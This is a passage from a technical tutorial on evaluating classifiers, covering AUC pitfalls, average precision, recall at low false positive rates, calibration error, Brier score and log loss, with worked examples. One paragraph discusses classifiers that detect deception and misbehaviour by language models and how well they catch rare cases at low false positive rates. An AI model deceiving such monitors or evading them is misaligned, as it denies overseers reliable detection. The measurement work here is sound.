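Pooling groups can also make a classifier look better than it is within any group. Suppose 90 of the 100 cases in one group are positive and all 100 score 0.8, while 10 of the 100 cases in another are positive and all 100 score 0.2. The AUC within each group is 0.5, but the pooled AUC is 0.9, because the group with more positives has the higher score.

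Whether to pool depends on how people will use the scores. If one threshold will apply to everyone, comparisons between groups matter, and the pooled AUC includes them. If each group will have its own threshold or ranked list, the AUC within each group matters instead. Schoess and von Wangenheim took the second approach with their forecasts, ranking the 64 future positions of each time window separately and averaging the results over windows. With a pooled ranking, a model could score better by separating busy windows from quiet ones, even if it could not order the days within any window.

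### Cross-validation folds

In cross-validation, each fold's scores come from a different model. Pooling these scores to compute one AUC assumes that the models' scales are interchangeable. With ten folds of equal size and class balance, 90% of the positive-negative pairs in the pooled data have scores from two different models.

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, ran a four-fold cross-validation of a text classifier on a data set in which 2.5% of documents were positive. The AUCs of the folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, averaging 92%. Pooling all the scores gave an AUC of 80%, because two of the four models had scales far out of line with the others. Forman and Scholz recommend averaging the AUCs of the folds unless the researcher wants to penalise scores that are not comparable between folds. They also found that WEKA, a popular program, pooled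 the scores in one interface and averaged the AUCs in another.

Score scales can differ between folds systematically as well as by chance. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, explain why. Most classifiers give higher scores when positives are more common in their training data. If a fold contains many positives, fewer remain for training, so the model gives that fold lower scores. In simulations with random data, where the correct AUC is 0.5, Parker and colleagues saw pooled AUCs below 0.3. Averaging the AUCs of the folds avoided the bias.

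The bias is greatest in leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a separate model for each case on all the others. Suppose that, for the eight cases, each model learns nothing and just predicts the prevalence in its training data. With a positive case left out, 3 of the remaining 7 cases are positive, so the model gives it 0.43. With a negative case left out, 4 of the 7 are positive, so the model gives it 0.57. Every positive case then scores below every negative one, and the AUC is 0.

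Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that a predictor that outputs minus the training prevalence always has an AUC of 1 under leave-one-out cross-validation. On random data, real models mostly had AUCs below 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23, and random forests, whose predictions stay less close to the training average, averaged 0.48. Removing one random training case with the opposite label to the left-out case keeps the training prevalence constant and removes the bias. On 49 public data sets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81.

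Averaging over folds doesn't work for leave-one-out, because each fold has only one case and an AUC needs at least one positive and one negative. It is also imprecise on small data sets. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) describes an alternative that leaves out one positive and one negative case at a time and checks whether a model trained on the rest orders them correctly. Both scores in each comparison then come from the same model. This would take 16 models for the eight cases, one for each pair, and 10,000 for a data set with 100 cases of each class.

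### Averaging the scores of several models

Rescaling one model's scores leaves its own AUC unchanged, but it can change the AUC of an average that includes those scores. Suppose A is the classifier from the running example, and a second model, B, scores the same eight cases.

| Case | A | B | A + B | A + 10 × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| positive | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
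| negative | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| positive | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| positive | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.4 |
| negative | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| negative | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| negative | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| **AUC** | 0.875 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The sum of the two models' scores ranks the cases in the same order as their average. Its AUC is 1 because the models make different mistakes. If B's scores ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, B's AUC would still be 0.75, but B would dominate the sum, and the sum's AUC would fall to 0.75 as well.

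Averaging each case's ranks instead of its scores removes the dependence on scale, and here it also gives an AUC of 1. But a rank is defined only relative to a set of cases, so scoring a single new case requires a fixed reference set.

### Temperature scaling with three or more classes

Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfident neural networks. It divides all of a case's logits by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

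p_j = e^(z_j/T) / (sum of e^(z_k/T) over all classes k)

With two classes, the probability of the more likely class is 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature. A case with a larger gap has a higher top probability at every temperature, so changing T never reorders the cases. With three or more classes, changing T can reorder them, as in the following example, where each case has three logits.

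| Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.379 |
| (3, 2.5, −10) | 0.622 | 0.450 |

At a temperature of 1, the gap between the two largest logits matters most, and it is 2 for (2, 0, 0) but only 0.5 for (3, 2.5, −10). A high temperature brings the class probabilities closer together. Both lower classes in (2, 0, 0) then take a large share of the probability, but only one does in (3, 2.5, −10), because −10 is still far below the other logits. If the classifier is right about (2, 0, 0) and wrong about (3, 2.5, −10), the pair is ordered correctly at T = 1 and incorrectly at T = 10. The same formula applies to every case, but it uses all three logits, and no strictly increasing function of the old top probability gives the new one.

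Researchers disagree about how much these swaps matter. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats them as very rare because the top probabilities of two cases are equal only at isolated temperatures. But once the probabilities cross, the order can stay reversed over a wide range of temperatures. In the example, they cross at about 2.2, and the order is reversed at every higher temperature.

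In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) studied 523 classifiers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They found that temperature scaling usually raised the AUC for separating correct predictions from mistakes by confidence. Some of the gain may come from fewer probabilities saturating at 1. It is safest to recompute the AUC after temperature scaling, as *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) does for a similar ranking metric.

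### Changing the test cases

Changing the prevalence alone leaves AUC unchanged. If the test set contained ten copies of each negative case in the running example, the prevalence would fall from 50% to 9%. But 140 of 160 pairs would be in the right order, so the AUC would still be 0.875. If the added negatives were new cases from the same population instead of copies, the AUC would stay the same on average.

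The pooled AUC of several groups is an exception, because it weights comparisons by how many positive and negative cases each group has. Suppose group X had three positive cases at 0.9 instead of one. Each group's AUC would still be 1, but the pooled AUC would rise from 0.75 to 0.875. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) similarly shows that when a classifier has several labels, the AUC of each label doesn't depend on its prevalence, but the AUC of all labels pooled in one ranking generally does.

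Adding cases that are easier or harder than the existing ones changes the AUC. The following table adds negative cases with a score of 0.05, lower than every existing score, to the running example.

| Easy negatives added | AUC | False positives at a threshold of 0.4 | FPR at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.969 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 36 | 0.9875 | 1 | 0.025 |

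The classifier is no better at the hard cases, and its flags still include the same false positive. Removing easy cases lowers the AUC. With labels for only the four cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5, the AUC would be 2/3.

A classifier's AUC depends on how hard the test cases are. In a simulation on the blog EFAVDB, the same classifier had an AUC close to 0.5 on a test set of borderline cases and a very high AUC on one full of clear-cut cases. AUCs from different test sets are therefore not comparable, even if the sets have the same prevalence. This is one reason *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* advises reviewers against averaging AUCs from different studies.

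A change over time can have a much larger effect than a change in prevalence. Kamat fitted a model to predict which new cryptocurrency tokens a monitoring program would record as having "graduated" to a regular trading pool. The AUC was 0.859 on the 15 days of data used for fitting and 0.464 on the next 14 days, although the prevalence was almost the same (0.205% and 0.221%). Some decline is normal on new data, but here the model's ranking had become no better than chance.

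EFAVDB suggests always reporting the AUC of a fixed baseline model on the same test set and using the difference as a rough correction for difficulty. But this difference shrinks as the test set gets easier. On the original eight cases, the second classifier from the earlier significance test has an AUC 0.0625 higher than the running example. With 12 easy negatives added, the AUCs are 0.984 and 0.969, a difference of 0.016. On both test sets, the better classifier misorders half as many pairs as the other, so comparing values of 1 − AUC is more informative here than subtracting the AUCs.

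## Other metrics that use only the ordering

AUC is one of several metrics that depend only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing the ADNEX model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC, partial AUC and average precision unchanged. The metrics differ in how much weight they give each part of the ordering. AUC counts every positive-negative pair equally, while most of the others concentrate on the cases with the highest scores. Those may be the only cases that matter to a fraud team that can investigate 50 transactions a day.

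### Two classifiers with the same AUC

The eight cases in the running example, sorted from highest score to lowest, have the labels PPNPPNNN, where P is positive and N is negative. A rival classifier that produced the order PPPNNPNN would have the same AUC, 0.875, but a different ROC curve. The two curves cross at an FPR of 0.25, with the rival's higher before that point and the running example's higher from there to 0.5.

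The TPR at a fixed FPR is the largest share of positive cases that a classifier can flag while keeping its FPR at or below a chosen limit. The rival looks better at a limit of 0, where its TPR is 0.75 and the running example's is 0.5. At a limit of 0.25, the running example looks better because its TPR rises to 1 while the rival's stays at 0.75. A later section covers how to find a threshold that keeps to the limit on new data.

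Partial AUC covers a range of limits. It is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to some maximum f. With f = 0.25, it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the running example and 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 for the rival. These numbers are hard to read because the largest possible value is f, so researchers often use a correction by McClish that gives a random ranking 0.5 and a perfect one 1:

scaled partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (partial AUC − f²/2) / (f − f²/2))

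The scaled values are 0.71 and 0.86. The running example has the lower partial AUC for smaller f, but the two classifiers are equal at f = 0.5.

Precision among the top k is the share of positive cases among the k cases with the highest scores. For k = 3, it is 0.67 for the running example and 1 for the rival, but for k = 5 it is 0.8 for the running example and 0.6 for the rival. If k equals the number of positive cases, precision and recall are equal, here 0.75 for both classifiers. *VAE-Inf* (2026) sets k this way to compare anomaly detectors that come without a threshold. In a credit card data set where 0.17% of the transactions are fraudulent, it flags the 0.17% with the highest scores. This requires knowing the prevalence, which is easy to compute on a labelled test set but usually hard to find out elsewhere.

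Average precision needs no choice of k or limit. It takes the precision at the position of each positive case and averages these values. With m positive cases, of which the i-th from the top is at position r_i in the list,

average precision = (1/m) × sum over i of i/r_i

The running example has its positive cases at positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/5)/4 = 0.89. The rival has them at positions 1, 2, 3 and 6, so its average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/6)/4 = 0.92.

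Average precision is the usual way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (the TPR) as the threshold moves. *Ensemble Methods for Sequence Classification with Hidden Markov Models* (2024) defines it as the average of the precisions at each threshold, weighted by the change in recall. This definition also covers ties. Some software instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which can give a very different result. If a classifier gave all eight cases the same score, it would be useless, and its average precision would be 0.5. But the area under a straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall to a precision of 0.5 at full recall is 0.75. The correct path between two points is curved, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains. Published values of "average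 precision" can come from either method. For example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses the term for an area computed with straight lines.

### What changes when positives are rare

Suppose, as in the previous section, that the test set contains ten copies of each negative case, so only 4 of its 44 cases are positive.

| Metric | Running example | Rival | Running example, negatives × 10 | Rival, negatives × 10 |
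|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Scaled partial AUC up to an FPR of 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Precision among the top 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average precision | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Metrics built from TPR and FPR stay the same, while those built from precision mostly fall. In the running example, one negative case scored above two positive ones, and now ten do. Precision at those two positive cases drops from 3/4 and 4/5 to 3/13 and 4/14. The rival's precision-based metrics fall less because only its last positive case scores below any negatives.

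Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the general relationship. With r negative cases for every positive one,

precision = TPR / (TPR + r × FPR)

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) looks for a rare heart condition in data with 471 negatives per positive. A detector with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.01 would have a precision of 0.99 if the classes were balanced, but only 0.15 at this ratio. Average precision can therefore be modest even when a detector ranks well. It is 1 for a perfect ranking at any prevalence, but for a random ranking it is about equal to the prevalence, which is 0.002 here. The study warns against comparing average precision between data sets with different prevalence.

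No simple correction removes this dependence. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) tried subtracting the value for a random ranking, dividing by it, and rescaling so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. None of these worked, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. With the third method, the running example's score would fall from 0.78 to 0.59 when its negatives are copied ten times, and the rival's only from 0.83 to 0.77. Flach and colleagues proposed a more elaborate correction that transforms both precision and recall. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox that implements it, notes that it is often undefined for small samples with few positives. The 44 cases are an example, because the top case alone gives a recall of 0.25, above the prevalence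 of 0.09.

Average precision is also unaffected by negative cases that score below every positive one. In the previous section, adding 36 such cases raised the AUC of the running example from 0.875 to 0.9875, but its average precision would stay at 0.89.

### The dispute over AUC and average precision

Many machine-learning papers say that average precision is better than AUC when positives are rare, often citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, who simulated two classifiers that both had an AUC of 0.8. One scored a sizeable share of the positives above almost all the negatives. The other scored most positives fairly high, but its negatives were spread evenly over the whole scale, including the top. The score distributions imply that the first catches 32% of the positives at an FPR of 1%, and the second only 4%.

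Saito and Rehmsmeier compared two classifiers on 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. Each classifier's ROC curve was the same for both ratios. But when one classifier caught half of the positives, it also flagged 160 negatives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced set, so its precision fell from about three quarters to about a quarter. The precision-recall curves showed this drop, and also that the other classifier was better.

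They found a similar discrepancy in real data, with 111 microRNA genes (which code for short regulatory RNAs) among 13,555 candidates from a worm's genome. Of the five tools tested, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUC of 0.772 and the largest precision-recall area, 0.106, which is low but well above the 0.008 of a random ranking. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on methods that predict missing connections in networks, also found that the two metrics often ranked methods differently when there were ten negatives per positive. It recommends average precision or a measure of precision at the top of the list.

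McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rare positives are no reason to prefer average precision. They show that the two metrics differ mainly in how they weigh false positives. If each positive case's score serves as the threshold in turn,

AUC = 1 − average of FPR

average precision = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

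For the running example, the four FPRs are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, and the shares flagged are 1/8, 2/8, 4/8 and 5/8. The formulas give an AUC of 0.875 and an average precision of 0.89, as before. Average precision divides by the share flagged, which is small at high thresholds, so errors near the top of the list count for more.

In the order PNPPNPNN, two negative cases each sit directly above a positive one. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.8125. Swapping the upper pair raises average precision from 0.77 to 0.85, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.80. Correcting the higher of two such mistakes usually improves average precision more. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, but there are exceptions when the list starts with a run of negatives. In the order NNNNPPPNP, for example, correcting the lower mistake helps slightly more.

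This weighting can favour one group over another. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of 15 random small changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while choosing by average precision improved it in the group with more positives and made it worse in the other. On four real data sets, the same tendency appeared where the groups' prevalences differed most, but results were mixed elsewhere. They recommend AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and average precision when false positives are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern. They also used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers, and found that the claim that average precision suits rare positives better is often made without a citation or by citing a paper that does not make the claim.

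Richardson and colleagues trace the claim to a remark in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which offered an intuition for it but no demonstration. Richardson's team simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% were positive. Neither the typical AUC of each classifier nor the order of the three changed with prevalence. To separate classifiers whose curves cross, they recommend partial AUC up to an FPR of 0.1, which also does not change with prevalence. The scaled partial AUC is 0.71 and 0.57 for Saito and Rehmsmeier's two classifiers.

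Van Calster and colleagues also see no reason to call AUC misleading, but they object to both average precision and partial AUC. Average precision ignores true negatives, which usually matter in medicine, and partial AUC requires a minimum acceptable sensitivity or specificity that is not based on the costs of errors. They prefer to measure discrimination with AUC and the value of decisions with net benefit.

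The critics are right that rarity alone doesn't determine which metric to use. It matters more whether anyone will act on cases below the top of the list. If not, average precision is informative, provided that the test set has the same prevalence as the cases the classifier will be used on. Saito and Rehmsmeier are also right that a biologist can learn almost nothing from an AUC of 0.886 about how many of the flagged candidates are real genes. The cancer study reports both metrics for this reason.

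### Recall at a low false positive rate

Researchers who study privacy attacks changed their standard metric because of this problem. A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier work for reporting only accuracy or AUC. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both attacks have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat to anyone.

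A real attack on an image classifier had the opposite weakness and was good only at recognising images that were not in the training data. It treated an image as a likely member of that data if the model's error on it was low. Its accuracy was 60% on a balanced set of members and non-members, but among the 1% of images it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time. Its TPR was no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and it was zero at an FPR of 0.1%.

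Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which enlarge the low-FPR corner. They prefer the TPR and FPR to precision and recall because the share of members in the population is often unknown. Their recommendation caught on, and *LeakBoost* (2026) describes a focus on low FPRs as the convention in the field. It reports the TPR at low FPRs and partial AUC as its main metrics, and AUC only for comparison with older studies.

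One proposal is for AI alignment researchers to adopt the same practice for classifiers that detect deception and other misbehaviour by language models. Such behaviour may be rare, and some of these classifiers already have AUCs of about 0.99, which leaves little room for improvements to show in the AUC. An AUC of 0.99 also doesn't guarantee that a classifier will catch anything at very low FPRs. If 1% of negatives score above every positive and the rest score below every positive, the AUC is 0.99, but the classifier catches nothing at any FPR below 1%. If instead 99% of positives score above every negative and the rest score below every negative, the AUC is still 0.99, but the classifier can catch 99% of positives with no false positives.

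Measuring the TPR at a low FPR takes many negative cases. With 1,000 negatives, a limit of 0.1% allows one false positive, so the result depends on the two highest-scoring negatives. The running example has only four negatives, so any limit below 25% allows no false positives.

### Does reasoning help a language model classify?

One classifier can have higher accuracy than another but lower recall at a low FPR. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2026) found this when it tested whether language models classify better if they reason first. The two tasks were to decide whether a user's prompt or a model's reply was unsafe, and to decide whether an answer was supported by the accompanying documents. The models were versions of Llama and Qwen and several models built to reason, all from 2025 or earlier, and some were fine-tuned for the task. Each classified the same texts with and without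 reasoning. The score was the probability that the model gave to the positive label, such as "Unsafe", when stating its answer.

Reasoning raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned to detect unsafe text, from 76.9% to 80.6% over nine data sets. But it lowered recall at a 1% FPR from 40.0% to 13.8%. At its default threshold, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which would be far too many for most chatbots. On one data set, the model with reasoning had an accuracy of 84.8% but a recall of zero at a 1% FPR.

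The other models showed a similar pattern. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, by up to 11.1 percentage points among the fine-tuned models. However, it lowered the same Llama model's accuracy on unsafe text before fine-tuning, from 80.0% to 77.7%. Reasoning also lowered every model's recall at a 1% FPR, averaged over data sets. The gap was smaller at FPRs of 3% and 5%.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. With reasoning, most scores were close to 0 or 1, and those of wrongly flagged texts climbed as the reasoning went on. In one example, a user asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools, and the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. But recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores, so more extreme scores cannot lower it by themselves. It falls when reasoning moves harmless texts like this one above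 unsafe ones.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave worse results than using the label probabilities. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, run without reasoning, average recall on unsafe text at a 1% FPR was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with probabilities. Stated confidence gave zero recall on five of the nine data sets. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to models using only a few distinct values. If more than 1% of the safe texts share the highest value, any threshold that flags some text exceeds the FPR limit. The two kinds of score still ranked the texts similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8.

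Reasoning did help on one data set, which contains questions about COVID-19. QwQ-32B rarely flagged a correct answer there after reasoning, and its recall at a 1% FPR was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked best overall. For detecting unsupported answers, the average had a recall of 58.0% at a 1% FPR, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it, and it was as accurate as reasoning alone.

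### Outcomes with more than two values

Rank metrics also exist for outcomes that are not binary, such as survival time. The concordance index, or C index, is the share of pairs with different outcomes that the scores put in the right order, with half credit for tied scores. Suppose four patients survive for 1, 2, 3 and 4 years, and a model ranks them correctly except that it swaps the last two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the C index is 0.83. Kendall's tau, an older rank correlation, subtracts the share of wrong pairs from the share of right ones, which gives 0.67. Without ties, the C index equals (tau + 1)/2.

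Gneiting and Walz's coefficient of predictive ability gives more weight to pairs whose outcomes are further apart in the ranking. The model misorders only two neighbours, so its coefficient is higher, at 0.9. If all outcomes are different, the coefficient equals (rho + 1)/2, where rho is Spearman's rank correlation. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2026), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, develop a closely related measure and extend DeLong's test to it and to the C index, so researchers can test whether two models differ on any outcomes that can be ordered. When there are only two outcome values, the C index and the new measure both equal AUC.

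## Judging scores as probabilities with log loss and the Brier score

Dividing the eight scores by ten would change none of the rank-based metrics. That is fine for someone who only uses the scores to work down a list from the top. But a patient who is told that a tumour has a 0.8 probability of being malignant needs that number to be right, and so does a surgeon who operates differently when the probability is above 10%. The scores in the running example all lie between 0 and 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and measure how accurate they are.

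### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Checking calibration means comparing the stated probabilities with how often the outcome occurs. Few test sets have enough cases at each exact probability for this, so researchers group cases with similar probabilities into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of positives in each bin against the average stated probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. Points below it mean the probabilities are too high, and points above it mean they are too low.

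Suppose we split the running example at 0.5. The four cases in the upper half have an average score of 0.75, and three of them are positive. The four in the lower half have an average of 0.25, and one is positive. Both points lie on the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed share, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

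ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |average probability − share of positives|

The ECE of the running example depends on the number of bins, though the scores stay the same. With two bins, it is 0. With four bins of equal width, each bin holds two cases and has a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. With ten bins, each case has its own bin and the ECE is 0.325.

Wide bins hide errors, because a probability that is too high can cancel one that is too low. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only make the calibration error look smaller. Narrow bins with few cases make it look larger. If a bin contains a single case whose true probability is 0.5, and the classifier outputs 0.5, the outcome is still either 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear to be off by 0.5. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*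 (2026) shows that this kind of bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. One proposal is to make the number of bins proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so that doubling the bins takes eight times as many cases.

Equal-width bins work especially badly when most probabilities are close together, since a few bins then hold nearly all the cases. Putting the same number of cases in each bin has less bias, according to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025). The choice of bins can change the ECE by more than the differences a researcher wants to measure. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2 how confident it was in its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of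 answers. An ECE is hard to interpret without knowing the binning method, and two ECEs are comparable only if they use the same method.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score need no bins, because they compare each probability with its own outcome. If p is the stated probability that a case is positive, and y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

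log loss = average of −ln(p) for positive cases and −ln(1 − p) for negative cases

Lower is better for both metrics, and 0 is perfect. The positive case scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and 0.105 to the log loss sum. The negative case scored 0.7 adds 0.49 and 1.204, more than any other case.

The following table gives the results for the running example, the two transformations that leave its ranking unchanged, and two other classifiers. One of these classifiers gives every case 0.5, and the other gives every positive case 0.51 and every negative case 0.49.

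| | As given | Squared | Divided by ten | 0.5 for every case | 0.51 or 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE, two bins | 0 | 0.175 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.191 | 0.436 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Log loss | 0.456 | 0.541 | 1.387 | 0.693 | 0.673 |

Squaring the probabilities lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.325, although half of the cases are positive. Dividing the original probabilities by ten lowers the average to 0.05. The ranking of the cases stays the same, but both the Brier score and log loss become much worse than for a classifier that assigns every case a probability of 0.5.

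In the last column, by contrast, the classifier separates the two classes perfectly, and a threshold of 0.5 would make no mistakes. But its probabilities are so close to 0.5 that its Brier score is barely better than if it always predicted 0.5.

Two classifiers can also have the same Brier score and very different rankings. In an example from Prati and Johari, two sets of probabilities for four cases and three labels both have a Brier score of 0.271, but their AUCs, averaged over the labels, are 0.72 and 0.44. In a collection of forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that AUC was only weakly associated with the Brier score but strongly associated with the part of it that reflects discrimination.

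Log loss and the Brier score are hard to interpret without a baseline, because both depend on prevalence. A classifier that always predicts the prevalence π has a Brier score of π(1 − π). This is 0.25 when half of the cases are positive but only 0.0099 when 1% are, so a Brier score of 0.01 for a rare disease can come from a model that gives every patient the same prediction.

Suppose again that the test set contains ten copies of each negative case, so that one case in eleven is positive. The AUC of the running example stays at 0.875, and its Brier score hardly moves, from 0.150 to 0.156. But a constant forecast of 1/11 now has a Brier score of 0.083, so the classifier does clearly worse than the constant forecast, where before it did clearly better. It also does worse on log loss, at 0.469 against 0.305 for the constant forecast. The scores were about right when half of the cases were positive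 and are now far too high. Prati and Johari prove that if at least one stated probability occurs among both positive and negative cases, a classifier that is perfectly calibrated at one prevalence is miscalibrated at every other.

### Why the true probability has the best expected score

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. To see why, take one case that is positive with probability p, and suppose that the forecaster states q. The expected Brier score is

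p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

If an event has probability p, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only if q = p, so forecasting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. If p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 0.9 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to that.

The expected log loss is

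−p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p. When p = 0.7, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected log loss of 0.611, and forecasting 0.9 raises it to 0.765.

Some reasonable-looking measures are not proper, including the average absolute error, |q − y|. Its expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), which falls as q rises when p is above 0.5, so stating 1 minimises the expected error. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would expect an error of 0.42 from stating 0.7 and 0.3 from stating 1. With one case per bin, ECE equals the average absolute error, so selecting models by ECE with very narrow bins favours exaggerated probabilities.

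The argument also holds for a whole test set. The expected total score is the sum of the expected scores for each case, so stating the true probability for each one is still best, even if the outcomes depend on one another.

### How much a confident error costs

The Brier score and log loss differ most when a classifier assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong outcome. The table shows the penalty for a single case under each metric, depending on the probability the classifier assigned to the actual outcome.

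| Probability given to the actual outcome | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The penalty for a single case is at most 1 under the Brier score but has no upper limit under log loss, so the two metrics can disagree about whether a classifier beats always predicting 0.5. If the negative case at 0.7 in the running example scored 0.99 instead, the Brier score would rise from 0.150 to 0.211, still better than the 0.250 from always predicting 0.5. Log loss would rise from 0.456 to 0.881, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 0.5. At a score of exactly 1, log loss would be infinite, however good the other seven probabilities were. The AUC would be 0.75 at either score, since 0.99 already puts the case above every positive one.

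Log loss is the better choice when the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters. If the event happens, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.998 and almost exactly 1, but log losses of 6.9 and 13.8. However, one mislabelled case can dominate the average log loss. A predicted probability that saturates at exactly 1 causes a similar problem, because the loss is infinite if the prediction is wrong. Software often replaces 0 and 1 with values just inside the range to avoid this, but the result then depends on the replacement. The loss for a wrong prediction is 16.1 if the replacements are 10⁻⁷ from 0 and 1, and 34.5 if they are 10⁻¹⁵ away.

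ECE is the least sensitive of the three to a single large error. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that ECE averages within bins, so one very wrong prediction may barely affect it.

### Does AUC reward true probabilities?

If outcomes are independent, no ordering has a higher expected AUC than the one given by the true probabilities. Byrne (2016) proves this in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*. The relative order of any two cases matters only if one turns out positive and the other negative. Whichever one is positive, the two cases contribute one positive and one negative, and independence means the remaining cases are unaffected, so the total number of positive-negative pairs has the same distribution. The case with the higher probability is more likely to be the positive one, so ranking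 it higher gives the higher expected AUC.

The true probabilities are never the only scores that maximize expected AUC, because squaring them or dividing them by ten leaves it unchanged. At best, AUC gives a forecaster a reason to rank cases correctly, but not to report accurate probabilities.

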